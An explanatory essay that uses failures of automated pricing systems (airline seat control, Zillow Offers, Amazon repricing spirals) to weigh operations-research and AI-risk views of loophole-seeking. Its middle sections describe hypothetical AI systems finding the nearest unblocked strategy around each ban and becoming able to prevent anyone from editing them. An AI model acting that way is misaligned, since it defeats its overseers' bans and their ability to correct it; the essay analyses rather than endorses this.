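# Automated pricing and trading systems that act before human review: what their failures say about AI risk

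## Optimizers, analysts and the argument at issue

Automated pricing and trading systems are programs that set prices, place bids or send buy and sell orders without waiting for a person to approve each action. Airlines use them to decide how many cheap seats to offer, online shops use them to keep up with competitors, and trading firms use them to trade shares within fractions of a second. They usually work, but some of their failures are famous. Two booksellers' programs once drove the price of a single book to $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US share prices fell and recovered within minutes. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost hundreds of millions of dollars in forty-five minutes of unintended trading.

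These failures bear on a dispute about artificial intelligence. Writers who hold the AI-risk view expect capable AI systems to find harmful ways of meeting the goals people give them, faster than people can close the loopholes. Sceptics who hold the operations-research view reply that engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. Operations research uses mathematics to plan production, routes and schedules. Its programs exploit every mistake in the data, and its practitioners find and repair the mistakes. Pricing and trading systems are a useful test because many of them do the same kind of calculation as factory-planning software, but act on the result before anyone has looked at it.

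### A planning problem with a wrong number in it

An optimizer is a procedure that compares many possible actions and picks the one that scores highest on a stated objective. Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025), in *It Was a Magical Box*, an interview study of people who build such programs, give a small example. A factory makes colour printers and black-and-white printers. The colour team can make at most 20 a day and the black-and-white team at most 30. Every printer has to pass through one machine that installs the paper tray, and that machine handles 35 a day. A colour printer earns $200 in profit and a black-and-white printer earns $70. With *c* for the number of colour printers and *b* for the number of black-and-white ones, the problem is:

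maximise 200*c* + 70*b*, subject to *c* + *b* ≤ 35, 0 ≤ *c* ≤ 20, 0 ≤ *b* ≤ 30, in whole numbers.

Only 531 plans satisfy these limits, and the best is 20 colour and 15 black-and-white printers, for $5,050 a day. Real problems can have millions of variables, and the solver (the software that does the search) uses better methods than trying every plan, but the task is still to find the best plan within the limits.

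Now suppose that a black-and-white printer sells for $250 and costs $180 to make, and that a clerk types the cost as $18. The printer's profit in the model rises from $70 to $232. The solver recommends making 30 black-and-white printers and 5 colour ones, with a reported profit of $7,960 a day. The plan would really earn $3,100, which is $1,950 less than the correct plan. The software gives no warning. *Optimization Tradecraft* (Brown and Rosenthal, 2008), a collection of advice from decades of work for companies and the US military, stresses that a solver cannot warn its user that the data are bogus.

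An analyst who reads the plan, though, can notice that it leaves three-quarters of the colour team's capacity idle, even though colour printers are known to be the more profitable product. She traces the problem to the cost table, corrects the entry, runs the solver again and gets 20 and 15. She may also add a check that rejects implausibly low costs in future. Her reading of the plan is analyst review, meaning a person's inspection of a computed solution before anyone carries it out. The mistyped cost is an exploited model error, meaning a mistake in a model that the chosen solution depends on and that makes the solution look better than it is. "Exploited" implies no intent, since the solver ranks plans by computed profit and the typing mistake raised the computed profit of every plan with many black-and-white printers in it.

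If the clerk had erred in the other direction and typed $280, black-and-white printers would have appeared to lose money and the solver would have dropped them. The factory would have earned $4,000 a day, less than it could have, but the reported figure would have been accurate. Because the solver favors overestimated options and drops underestimated ones, the errors that remain in its plan tend to be optimistic.

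### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that ordinary, unbiased uncertainty produces the same overestimation, even if no one mistypes anything. The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to be overestimated, because selection favours upward errors. In their example, which the reference entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are each truly worth 0. An analyst estimates each one separately, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then picks the option with the highest estimate. The expected value of that estimate is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, so the decision maker is disappointed by about 0.85 on average, even though no single estimate was biased. With thirty such options, the expected disappointment rises to about 2.04, so a wider search makes the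 problem worse.

The curse weakens when the options' true values differ more, because the option chosen is then more likely to be the best one. In Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), the expected disappointment is 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. The original paper understated these figures as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a fault in the simulation, which a consultant noticed and reported to Smith and Winkler.

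The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that this result is about errors in estimating what a choice will bring, and that the choice itself may be sound. If three options are all worth 0, choosing any of them is not a mistake. Gelman also accepts a reader's comparison with the winner's curse in bidding, where the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its costs.

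Smith and Winkler propose adjusting every estimate by Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". In the simplest case, the analyst starts from a prior belief that options of this type are worth *m* on average, with variance τ² among their true values. If an estimate *V* has error variance σ², the adjusted value is *m* + (*V* − *m*) × τ²/(τ² + σ²). When the two variances are equal, the adjustment halves the distance between the estimate and the average. The adjustment is only as good as the analyst's knowledge of σ, and analysts don't allow for errors such as a cost typed with a missing zero when they estimate σ.

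Inspecting the plan does little against the optimizer's curse in its pure form. An idle colour team looks wrong to a reviewer, but an option with an estimate of 0.85 looks decent even when the estimate is too high. Reviewers would find the pattern of overestimates only by comparing many forecasts with their outcomes.

### The sceptical argument

The operations-research view rests on three premises.

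1. Optimizers have exploited errors in their models for decades.
2. Analysts saw the errors.
3. The repairs held.

Sceptics conclude that loophole-seeking by AI systems should be manageable too. That conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the AI systems will resemble these optimizers in the ways that made their errors easy to catch.

It seems beyond dispute that optimizers exploit errors. Brown and Rosenthal write that optimization has earned its reputation for turning small changes in inputs into "breathtaking changes in advice". Much of their guidance is meant to contain this. They tell practitioners to put limits on every decision in a model and to try crude ratio tests first. For example, a practitioner might ask how many cars the factory could build with all the steel the world made this year. If the answer is 2.1 or 10 trillion, something in the data is wrong. They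 also recommend constraints that tie a new plan to the old one, such as a 2 percent limit on changes in the use of some resource, so that a trivial correction does not overturn the whole plan.

Decent evidence suggests that analysts look at solutions before anyone uses them. Lawless and colleagues interviewed 15 developers in the United States who had worked on optimization in manufacturing, logistics, health care, defence and other fields. Several relied on informal "sniff tests", reading the output to see whether it made sense. One caught impossible pick-up and drop-off times by eye. Others showed draft solutions to the people who would be affected by them, and those people objected. A transportation analyst with more than ten years' experience said that 99 percent of the time the customer would point to something missing from the model, and he would have to add it. The developers chose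 which projects to recall, so the interviews establish that review is routine but not how many errors it missed.

The claim that repairs held has the weakest support of the three. Brown and Rosenthal themselves remark that few analysts admit to failures, and Gorman (2026), in *The Fifth Column*, argues that the published record of operations research consists mostly of successes because nobody has a reason to write up the rest. He describes a failure of his own, a forecasting and optimization system he built for a company. A formal audit found first-year savings of more than 20 times the development cost. The system ran without interruption for more than two years while the company added features and monitored it less and less. When a recession came, the forecasts were repeatedly too high, and nobody was checking them. The model also overvalued production capacity because it still treated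 capacity as scarce when it no longer was. The company had let Gorman go months earlier to save money, and no one left could explain the recommendations. Users lost confidence, and the company shut the system down and returned to its old rules of thumb.

Gorman's story supports both sides of the argument. People stood between the recommendations and the actions, and they came to see that something was wrong, but diagnosis and repair failed. This is one system, described by its own builder, but it suggests that the catch-and-repair cycle depends on staff who still understand the model, and that a published record of successes will overstate how often such staff are present.

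The premise that analysts saw the errors also depends on a pause between solution and action. In the printer factory, somebody reads the plan before the shift starts. If the software sent its schedule straight to the production line, the mistyped cost would lose the factory $1,950 a day until someone questioned the accounts. The size of the loss is the rate of damage multiplied by the time until a person notices, and a trading program can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone has read one line of output. Some operations researchers now say much the same about their own field. *Assured autonomy* (2025) describes AI as moving "from advice to action" and warns that autonomy brings speed and scale but also makes small errors and rare failures more damaging. It concludes that more autonomy calls for more structure around the system, including clear rules about who decides what and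 records that people can inspect afterwards.

### What the AI-risk view predicts

The AI-risk view includes more specific claims than "optimizers exploit mistakes". Two come from Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many pages on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend).

Arbital's *Edge instantiation* hypothesises that, for most objectives people might write down or teach, the highest-scoring solution is an extreme one that looks weird to the people who wrote the objective. In its main example, the researcher Bill Hibbard proposes training AI systems to make humans smile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, answered that the top-scoring outcome would be an enormous number of microscopic smiley faces, because getting the most smiles out of a fixed amount of matter requires making each one as small as possible. The page credits the computer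 scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that a program maximising some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values.

The correct printer plan is extreme, since it runs both the colour team and the tray machine at their limits, but it is harmless because the model includes what matters to the factory. Suppose the factory also lets the solver choose how many minutes to spend inspecting each printer. Inspection adds to the wage bill, and the objective leaves out the cost of faulty printers, so the solver sets inspection time to zero.

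If the managers respond by forbidding zero seconds, they will get one second. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* predicts that an optimizer forbidden one unwanted route will take the most similar route still allowed. In its example, an AI system whose goal is human happiness plans to give people heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for that. Each ban works as written, but the system then finds a similar plan that the ban doesn't cover. It moves on to cocaine, then to a new drug on no prohibited list, then to paying humans to administer heroin, then to an advertising campaign for voluntary use.

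Arbital sets three conditions on this. The system must be searching, so that blocking one option leads it to a similar one. The domain must be rich enough that nobody could be sure of having described all the neighbouring options. And the programmers must lack an exact definition of what they want. The printer problem fails the second condition because an analyst could check all 531 plans. The inspection problem is also easy to fix by adding the cost of returned printers to the objective. Arbital claims that no available addition to the objective would fully capture human values in general, so programmers have to keep adding bans.

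Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the page's comments that sensible developers would not build a system that maximises an explicit goal minus a list of penalties, because such a design looks doomed for many reasons. He may be right about advanced AI, but in operations research an objective with numerical penalties for broken constraints is a standard tool, which Brown and Rosenthal recommend.

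In the drug story, too, people review the system's plans. The programmers notice each plan before the system carries it out, because by assumption the system is transparent or checks its plans with users. The danger begins only when the system is capable enough that it can prevent anyone from editing it. Arbital adds that early cases of edge instantiation may be mild and look easy to patch, which would mislead people into thinking they could handle the problem. If the AI-risk view implies that patches on weak systems will appear to work, then a long record of such successes cannot count heavily against that view, and it cannot count in its favour either. The informative cases are those in which a system gained new options after it was patched.

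### Programs that do not search

All of this concerns optimizers, but several of the famous failures didn't involve one. A fixed rule is a program that computes its action from a formula without comparing alternatives, such as "charge 0.9983 times the rival's price". If the rival charges $50, the rule sets a price of $49.92 (rounded up to the nearest cent). It works the same way when the rival charges $5 million, because no step in the program compares the resulting price with any other.

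Fixed rules can do great damage as fast as any optimizer, but they do not search for errors in a model or switch to the next-best option when one is banned. A price ceiling added to a fixed rule simply caps the price, whereas an optimizer given the same ceiling may recover the money through a delivery charge. A disaster caused by a fixed rule is therefore evidence about what happens without a pause for review, but not about loophole-seeking. The distinction can be less clear in practice, for instance when an optimizer runs overnight to choose the numbers that a fixed rule applies during the day.

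### Five questions for each case

Five questions separate the operations-research view from the AI-risk view better than the size of a loss does.

1. Did the system search for its action? Edge instantiation and nearest unblocked strategy apply only if it compared alternatives.
2. Was the fault in the objective, the model or the code? An objective can omit something people care about, as with the printer inspections. A model can contain a false belief about costs or demand. Code can simply do something other than what its programmers meant.
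3. What stopped it? An analyst may have caught the problem before the system acted, or a person may have pulled the plug after the damage began. An automatic stop, which is a limit that halts or blocks a program's actions without waiting for a person, may have done the job, or the losses may have run until someone outside the firm stepped in.
4. Did the repair hold? A repair that lasted while the system stayed the same is weaker evidence than one that lasted after the system gained new options.
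5. Did the system work against correction? This means that the system's own choices made it harder for people to stop or change it. Damage that came too fast for anyone to react does not count.

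## Model errors in airline seat control and automated house buying

The analyst in the printer factory caught the mistyped cost because the plan looked wrong. People could also check the results of airline seat control and Zillow's house-buying business, but those looked fairly normal. When an airline sells somewhat fewer full-fare tickets than it forecast, or a company offers a few percent too much for a house, it looks like ordinary bad luck.

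### Littlewood's rule

An airline that sells a seat cheaply today may have to turn away a full-fare customer tomorrow, but if it holds the seat back, the seat may fly empty. In 1972 Littlewood, of the British airline BOAC, proposed a rule for making this choice, which became the starting point of revenue management, the use of mathematics to control the prices and availability of products such as airline seats.

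Suppose the full fare is $400 and the low fare is $200. Selling a seat at the low fare brings in $200 for certain. Holding it back brings in $400 multiplied by the chance that a full-fare customer turns up for it. The airline should keep holding back seats until that chance falls to 200/400, or one half. In general, if *f*₁ is the full fare, *f*₂ the low fare and *D* the number of full-fare customers, the airline should protect an *n*th seat as long as

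*f*₁ × P(*D* ≥ *n*) ≥ *f*₂.

Suppose the airline estimates from its records a 70 percent chance of at least 40 full-fare customers, a 50 percent chance of at least 50 and a 30 percent chance of at least 60. At a full fare of $400, the 40th protected seat earns $280 on average, the 50th earns $200 and the 60th earns $120. If the low fare is $200, the airline should protect 50 seats and offer the rest at that fare. If the low fare is $280, it should protect only 40.

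Revenue managers call the number of seats held back the protection level. Seat control of this type calculates that level with a formula. It still counts as an optimizer, because a program that computed the expected revenue at every possible level and picked the level with the most revenue would find the same number.

### The spiral-down effect

Littlewood's rule gives the right answer if all the low-fare customers book before the full-fare customers and each customer wants only one of the two fares. But many customers who would pay $400 if necessary will pay $200 if they can. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses what happens when an airline ignores this flexibility and keeps updating its forecasts from its own sales. Flexible customers take cheap seats, so the airline records fewer full-fare sales. It concludes that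 full-fare demand is weak and protects fewer seats for full-fare customers on the next flight, which lets even more of these flexible customers buy cheap seats.

In a simple example, a plane has 100 seats and the fares are $400 and $200. Each flight attracts 80 buyers, all of whom would pay $400 but take a $200 seat if one is available. The airline forecasts that full-fare demand will equal the number of full-fare tickets it sold on the previous flight, and it reserves that many seats for full-fare buyers. On the first flight, it reserves 50.

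| Flight | Seats protected | Sold at $200 | Sold at $400 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 50 | 30 | $22,000 |
| Second | 30 | 70 | 10 | $18,000 |
| Third | 10 | 80 | 0 | $16,000 |
| With the low fare closed | 100 | 0 | 80 | $32,000 |

From the fourth flight on, the airline protects no seats at all and earns $16,000 each time, half of what it could have earned.

This is an exploited model error, at least at the start. A system that expects to fill the plane on the first flight forecasts $30,000 in revenue and gets $22,000, because its model assumes that cheap seats do not affect full-fare demand. Comparing forecasts with outcomes, the usual way to find such errors, is not much help here. The forecasts of full-fare sales are too high by 20, then 20, then 10, and an analyst who notices this will naturally want to lower them, which drives the spiral. By the fourth flight the airline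 correctly forecasts no full-fare sales, even though its policy is the worst available.

The protection level falls faster when more seats go empty. With 80 buyers for 100 seats, full-fare sales are 20 below the protection level on each flight until they reach zero. With 95 buyers they are only 5 below, so the protection level takes ten flights to fall from 50 seats to zero, and the decline is harder to notice. With 100 buyers or more, the protection level doesn't fall, but it isn't corrected either. An airline that protects 50 seats sells exactly 50 at full fare, and one that protects 20 sells exactly 20, so either level appears to be right.

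The example is deliberately crude, since no airline would base a forecast on a single flight. A conference paper of the same title by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) gives a more realistic one, in which an average of 150 customers want 100 seats and the low fare is 70 percent of the full fare. A third of the customers will buy only low-fare tickets, a third are flexible, and a third will buy only full-fare tickets. The groups arrive in that order. The revenue manager's model leaves out the flexible group and assumes 75 customers of each of the other two types.

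The best protection level in this example is 95 seats, but the manager's mistaken model recommends 70. If the full fare is 1, the arrival rates imply an expected revenue of roughly 91 at that level, compared with 96 or 97 at the best one. The manager then updates the protection level after each flight. In ten simulated runs that began with every seat protected, these updates lowered the level to zero, the worst possible value, where the airline earns about 71. The manager would have earned much more by using the mistaken model without updating it.

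Airlines correct their sales records for customers they had to turn away, a practice known as unconstraining, but this does not fix the problem. Kleywegt and colleagues also consider a manager who keeps counting customers after the plane is full. That manager's count of full-fare customers still depends on the protection level, because it leaves out everyone who bought a cheap seat while cheap seats were open.

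### Analysts' overrides and the repair

Kleywegt and colleagues describe a revenue manager who follows the rule on every flight, so their results do not show how often analysts at real airlines overrode a falling protection level or whether the overrides made money. Still, the small example suggests that occasional overrides may not be enough.

Suppose an analyst who knows the route sees that the system has protected no seats on the fourth flight, decides this is a mistake and closes the low fare. The flight earns $32,000. The system records 80 full-fare sales and protects 80 seats on the next flight. But 20 buyers then get cheap seats, so the system records only 60 full-fare sales and protects fewer seats again. Revenue over the next four flights is $28,000, $24,000, $20,000 and $16,000. The analyst's correction was right and the system used it to update its forecast, but the effect was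 gone after four flights because the model still didn't account for flexible customers. She would have to override the system on every flight, and then there would be no reason to use it.

A lasting fix has to change the airline's forecast from how many full-fare customers there are to what customers will buy when offered a particular set of fares. Kleywegt and colleagues point to a model of this kind from Talluri and van Ryzin in 2001. In it, the chance that a customer buys each ticket depends on which other tickets are on sale. In the small example, such a model would predict 80 full-fare sales with the low fare closed and 30 with 50 low-fare seats open, so it would close the low fare.

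Putting this into airline practice took longer. Practitioners looked for extensions of Littlewood's rule that could handle flexible customers, but the right one was harder to find than they had expected. Ways to prevent the spiral were still a master's thesis topic in 2009, in Eijken's *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*. The theory shows what a correct model needs to contain, but not how many airlines adopted one or how much money it saved them.

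It is also hard to say how long the error lasted. Kleywegt and colleagues say that some practitioners knew of the effect, and the earliest demonstration they cite is a simulation that Boyd, Kambour and Tama presented at a conference in 2001, twenty-nine years after Littlewood's paper. People in the industry therefore did find the error, probably before the theorists wrote it up, which is decent evidence for the operations-research view. But Kleywegt and colleagues analyse stylised models, name no airline, and give no date when any real airline began or stopped losing money this way.

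The case offers less support for the AI-risk view. The system repeated the same calculation with the next flight's data and did not search for a way around the analyst's correction, so nothing in the spiral resembles a nearest unblocked strategy.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow's failure was much better documented, because it ended in a public announcement and a lawsuit. Zillow is an American property website known for the Zestimate, an automated estimate of a home's current value, which it publishes for more than 100 million homes. In April 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, a service that bought homes directly from their owners, repaired them and resold them. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that this business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead (Fortune, 2021), so an accurate estimate of current value was not enough.

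People were involved in Zillow's pricing from the beginning. The *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), from a lawsuit that investor Jeremy Jaeger brought against Zillow on behalf of its shareholders, gives the fullest description of the process. An owner who liked the Zestimate could ask for an offer. To produce an initial offer, pricing experts adjusted the Zestimate, and computer models estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. If the owner wanted to go on, a renovation team inspected the home, and Zillow subtracted the cost of repairs to get a final offer.

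In February 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate on its website as a live initial offer in some markets, and presented this as a sign of its confidence in the estimate. According to the complaint's allegations, as summarised in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2022), the change took the pricing expert out of the initial-offer step.

A company that bases its offers on a model's estimates can overpay for the homes it buys, even if the estimates are right on average. Owners choose whether to accept, and they know things about their homes that aren't in the model's data. They will tend to turn down offers that are too low and accept those that are too high. This is similar to the optimizer's curse, except that the sellers do the selecting.

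Suppose that Zillow's estimates are unbiased, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 5 percent, and that owners know what their homes are worth and accept any offer at or above that value. Half of them accept. The company's average error across all offers is zero, but it overpays by an average of about 4 percent for the homes it buys. Now suppose the company adds 7 percent to every offer to buy more homes. About 92 percent of owners accept, and the average overpayment rises to nearly 8 percent. The company buys almost twice as many homes, and its total overpayment more than triples.

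Real owners will often accept somewhat less than the market price for a quick and certain sale, so these figures are too pessimistic for an actual house buyer, but the direction of the effect seems hard to avoid. The complaint says that low offers drive sellers away while high offers leave the company with overvalued homes. It also quotes an analyst at the brokerage Wedbush, who wrote that most sellers who came to Zillow for an offer did not take it, so the offers sellers accepted could differ substantially from Zillow's offers overall. Simply Wall St, an investment website, suggests that the homes Zillow ended up with were "lemons", but presents this as an assumption. A direct test would compare the errors in accepted offers with the errors in rejected ones, and neither source does this.

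### The losses of 2021

Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021, or about 105 a day, and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 2 November it announced that it was closing its home-buying business. Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million in its third-quarter results because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for. That is roughly $31,000 for every home it bought in the quarter. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy, and planned to cut about 25% of its staff.

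Zillow already knew about those fourth-quarter losses. According to a separate Fortune article (2021), it had 9,800 unsold homes and another 8,200 under contract, with an expected loss of 5 to 7 percent across the portfolio. A person can stop a pricing program quickly, but that doesn't cancel the contracts the company has already signed.

Barton blamed the forecasts. On a call with investors, he said the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible" (Inman, 2021). If that is the whole story, Zillow Offers was a straightforward case of a company relying on a model that wasn't good enough.

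The lawsuit instead alleges that staff deliberately raised the prices. According to the District Court's summary of the allegations, Zillow was missing its targets for buying homes in early 2021 and concluded that its models were underestimating how fast prices were rising. In June it released a version of the Zestimate that reacted more quickly to the market. It also started Project Ketchup, which added systematic increases, called "overlays", to its offers. The overlays raised offers well above what either the algorithm or its own pricing analysts had indicated. Between about June and August, the average increase was 4 to 8 percent across all markets.

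According to a later ruling by the same court, reprinted in the *Appendix* (2026) to Zillow's US Supreme Court petition, Zillow's purchases more than doubled in one quarter after the overlays began. At the time, Zillow attributed the growth to better pricing models and strong customer demand.

These allegations come from a plaintiff, rest partly on statements by unnamed former employees, and have not been tried in court. It seems fairly safe to say that the overlays existed, because Zillow argued on appeal that it had not revealed its use of manual overlays until 9 and 17 November 2021, after the period covered by the lawsuit. Their size and effect are less certain.

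Zillow allegedly used the overlays to raise its offers by 4 to 8 percent, and it then expected to lose 5 to 7 percent. If the alleged figures are about right, the overlays were large enough to explain most of the loss. Selection by sellers explains the timing less easily, because owners had been free to reject low offers since 2018 and the business was still making good money on each home in the spring. The overlays would also have made the selection problem worse, as in the example above.

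But the overlays do not show that the forecasts were sound. By the plaintiff's own account, Zillow added them because the models had been setting prices too low. In the second quarter of 2021, months before the losses, the company made about 5.8 percent on each home, well above its target range of plus or minus 2 percent. Jeremy Wacksman, the chief operating officer, said that a good part of the gain came from rising house prices. Staff noticed that the offers were low and raised them, but the correction went too far or came too late. An overlay of 7 percent might have looked sensible if prices had kept rising as they had in the spring.

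Zillow's pricing analysts had produced lower figures, but the company allegedly overrode them because it wanted to buy more homes. The case therefore doesn't fit the account of an unsupervised algorithm, or the more optimistic version of the operations-research view, since analyst review only works if someone acts on what the analysts find.

Zillow is also a weak test of loophole-seeking, because the newer Zestimate predicted prices and did not search among possible offers. It used a neural network, a type of program that learns patterns from data, to estimate a home's value from its features and local market. The closest thing to an exploited loophole was on the sellers' side, where thousands of owners could each decide whether Zillow's price was a good one.

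### How the error came to light

If Zillow overpaid for a home in July, the loss would not appear until the home sold or Zillow lowered its estimate of the resale price. The complaint alleges that Zillow lengthened this delay by trying to save money on homes it had overpaid for. It allegedly gave contractors less work on each home and paid them less for it, so contractors began to refuse jobs and unrenovated homes piled up. Zillow also reported in its quarterly results that limited capacity for renovation and resale pushed some sales into the next quarter.

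About five months passed between the first overlays and the closure. The chronology in the *Appendix* shows that outsiders made much of the problem public. On 17 October Bloomberg reported that Zillow would stop buying homes for the rest of the year. Zillow confirmed this the next day and blamed a backlog in renovations and a shortage of labour and supplies. On 31 October the investment bank KeyBanc reported that many of Zillow's homes were on sale for less than the company had paid. This finding required only a comparison of asking prices with purchase prices, not access to Zillow's models. On 2 November Zillow announced the write-down and the closure. Its staff may well have known of the problem earlier, and on the plaintiff's account some of them knew from the start that the offers were above their own estimates.

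The lawsuit will probably not resolve the question of the overlays. In October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to end it, subject to a judge's approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit over failed home-flipping*). The company admitted no wrongdoing (Stempel, *Zillow va verser 212,5 millions de dollars pour régler un recours collectif*).

Zillow never repaired the pricing system, so no one can know whether a repair would have kept working. Its later sales do favour Barton's explanation. By February 2022 Zillow was selling its remaining homes faster than it had projected, and on better terms. The company had set its offers too low in the spring and too high in the summer, and was apparently too pessimistic in the autumn.

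## Price and bid spirals between automated sellers and buyers

Zillow's offers were wrong by a few percent, and the losses took months to become public. In April 2011, two Amazon sellers were each asking more than a million dollars for a biology book. Anyone who opened the page could see that the prices were wrong, but the sellers' programs kept raising them for more than a week, and apparently neither seller looked.

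### The Making of a Fly

A researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology from 1992, and found 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen kept reloading the page and described the pattern he saw in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011). Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of a rival called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's price moved to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

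If bordeebook lists the book at $100, profnath's program sets its price at $99.83, and bordeebook's program then raises its own to $126.84. After another round, bordeebook's price is $160.89. Each round multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. This number is the loop gain, the factor by which each trip around a feedback loop multiplies a change. At one round a day, the price doubles about every 2.9 days (ln 2 / ln 1.268).

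Eisen's figures fit this closely. Soon after he began watching, bordeebook's price was $3,536,675.57. Eight rounds of growth take it to $23,698,655.93, its peak on 18 April. Starting from a more ordinary $135, reaching that peak would take about 51 rounds, or seven weeks. If the programs had repriced every second, the same climb would have taken less than a minute.

If one seller charges *a* times its rival's price and the rival charges *b* times the first seller's, a starting price *P* becomes *P* × (*ab*)ⁿ after *n* rounds. The price grows if *ab* is above 1 and shrinks towards zero if it is below 1. Profnath undercut its rival by only 0.17 percent, so prices would have climbed with any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17 percent, and the actual markup of 27 percent made them climb quickly.

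Two sellers who each set their price as a fixed multiple of the other's will almost always drift to an absurd price, because prices hold steady only if the product of the two multiples is exactly 1. Prices can settle if the rules also include a fixed amount. For example, if each seller charged half the other's price plus $20, both would end up at $40, and any departure from $40 would shrink to a quarter of its size each time the two sellers repriced in turn.

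A price cap stops the climb without changing the loop gain. If profnath's program had refused to go above $200, bordeebook's price would have stopped at $254.12, so a cap on one seller's program limits both. The prices would still have risen to those levels and stayed there. But a cap requires only a rough idea of what the book is worth, and even a cap of $1,000 would have prevented the embarrassment. (Stock exchanges set price limits for similar reasons.)

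On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.270589 times profnath's, so that change did not require a person to step in. Eisen concluded that somebody had finally noticed. That seems right, because profnath's usual rule could not have produced the drop, but Eisen did not see anyone make the change.

Resetting a price does not change the loop gain. With both rules still in place, bordeebook's next prices would have been about $171, $217 and $275. In *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, Anderson found the book at $237.19 on 23 April, four days after the reset and well above both reset prices. The old rules do not produce that figure from the reset prices, so something else had probably changed.

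Eisen observed the prices, ratios and timing, but had to guess at the motives. He supposed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a tiny margin. Bordeebook's reason for charging more was harder to see. Eisen favored the explanation that it did not own the book. Because it had far more customer ratings than most sellers, it could hope to attract an order at a higher price, then buy a copy elsewhere and cover the cost with the markup. If he was right, each rule made sense by itself, and neither seller could have found the fault by testing its own program alone.

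Both programs applied fixed rules and were not optimizing anything. Eisen reports no sale at the absurd prices, and buyers could still get inexpensive used copies. The sellers missed, at most, a few weeks of possible sales. Some learning programs reach moderately high prices, which can do more harm because customers still pay them.

### Goods for a penny

Absurdly low prices are more dangerous for a seller than absurdly high ones because people accept them. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reports that goods on Amazon's UK site went on sale for as little as 1p on the evening of 12 December 2014. The sellers all used RepricerExpress, which automatically adjusts prices to keep them competitive and was described on its website as "risk free and safe in every way".

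The wrong prices appeared between 7pm and 8pm. Go2Games, a video game retailer, shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for which customers paid £146.59. Another seller said he sold his entire inventory in under two hours. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* reports that one merchant put his loss at £100,000 of stock. These are the sellers' own figures, and they may include orders that Amazon later cancelled.

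The RepricerExpress failure may have been the booksellers' spiral in reverse. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) attributes the fault to a "self-reinforcing loop", but gives no source. If two sellers each undercut the other by 1 percent, the price falls about 2 percent per round (a loop gain of about 0.98), and a £20 game takes about 380 rounds to reach 1p. For that to happen within an hour, each round would have to take roughly ten seconds. That is possible, but a simple bug that replaced every price with the lowest one allowed would have looked the same to customers. Two days later, RepricerExpress was still trying to identify the cause. In either case, a minimum price for each item, set near its cost, would have prevented the losses, unless the bug was in the code that enforced the minimum.

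In these accounts, the customers were looking for good deals, much as homeowners were in Zillow's case, but nothing suggests that the software was comparing possible prices and picking the best one. Engadget's *Amazon UK glitch sells thousands of products for a penny* (2014) reports that one customer bought an incense holder and said she didn't even need it.

Amazon said it cancelled the vast majority of the orders at no charge to the sellers. It told sellers who had already shipped goods to ask the software company about compensation, but Fortune could not establish how much they would get. The cancellations also hurt some sellers' reputations. Go2Games had kept 100 percent positive feedback for two years, but its rating fell as customers complained.

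Most of the damage was reversible because shops take time to ship orders. During that delay, people could inspect and cancel orders the program had already accepted, which partly substituted for analyst review. A British consumer advocate told Channel 4 News that a contract may not exist until the seller dispatches the goods. One seller noted that Amazon could still cancel orders not marked for urgent shipping, so the sellers who offered the fastest delivery were probably the most exposed.

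### Bids that nobody expected to pay

Buyers' bids can also reach absurd levels when each bidder assumes someone else will set the price. In December 2009 Amazon began auctioning time on spare servers in its data centres as "spot instances". Each customer stated the most it would pay per hour for a server. Everyone who bid high enough got one and paid the same spot price, which could be far below their bids. If the spot price rose above a customer's bid, Amazon could take the server back at once.

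*Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing* (Agmon Ben-Yehuda et al., 2013) describes one auction that fits Amazon's public description. With *N* servers for sale, the *N* highest bidders win and all pay the highest losing bid. The seller can also set a hidden reserve price and ignore bids below it.

Suppose there are 100 servers, the reserve price is $0.50 an hour and each customer wants one server. If 100 customers bid $1,000 each, there is no losing bid, so they all pay $0.50 and the total bill is $50 an hour. If one more customer arrives and also bids $1,000, the highest losing bid is $1,000, so the winners now owe $100,000 an hour in total, although nobody has changed a bid.

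A high bid looks free because it usually doesn't affect what the bidder pays. If a server is worth $2 an hour to a customer, bidding $1,000 instead of $2 changes the outcome only when the price lands between those amounts, and the customer then pays more than the server is worth to them. That danger is easy to ignore if the price has never gone above $1.

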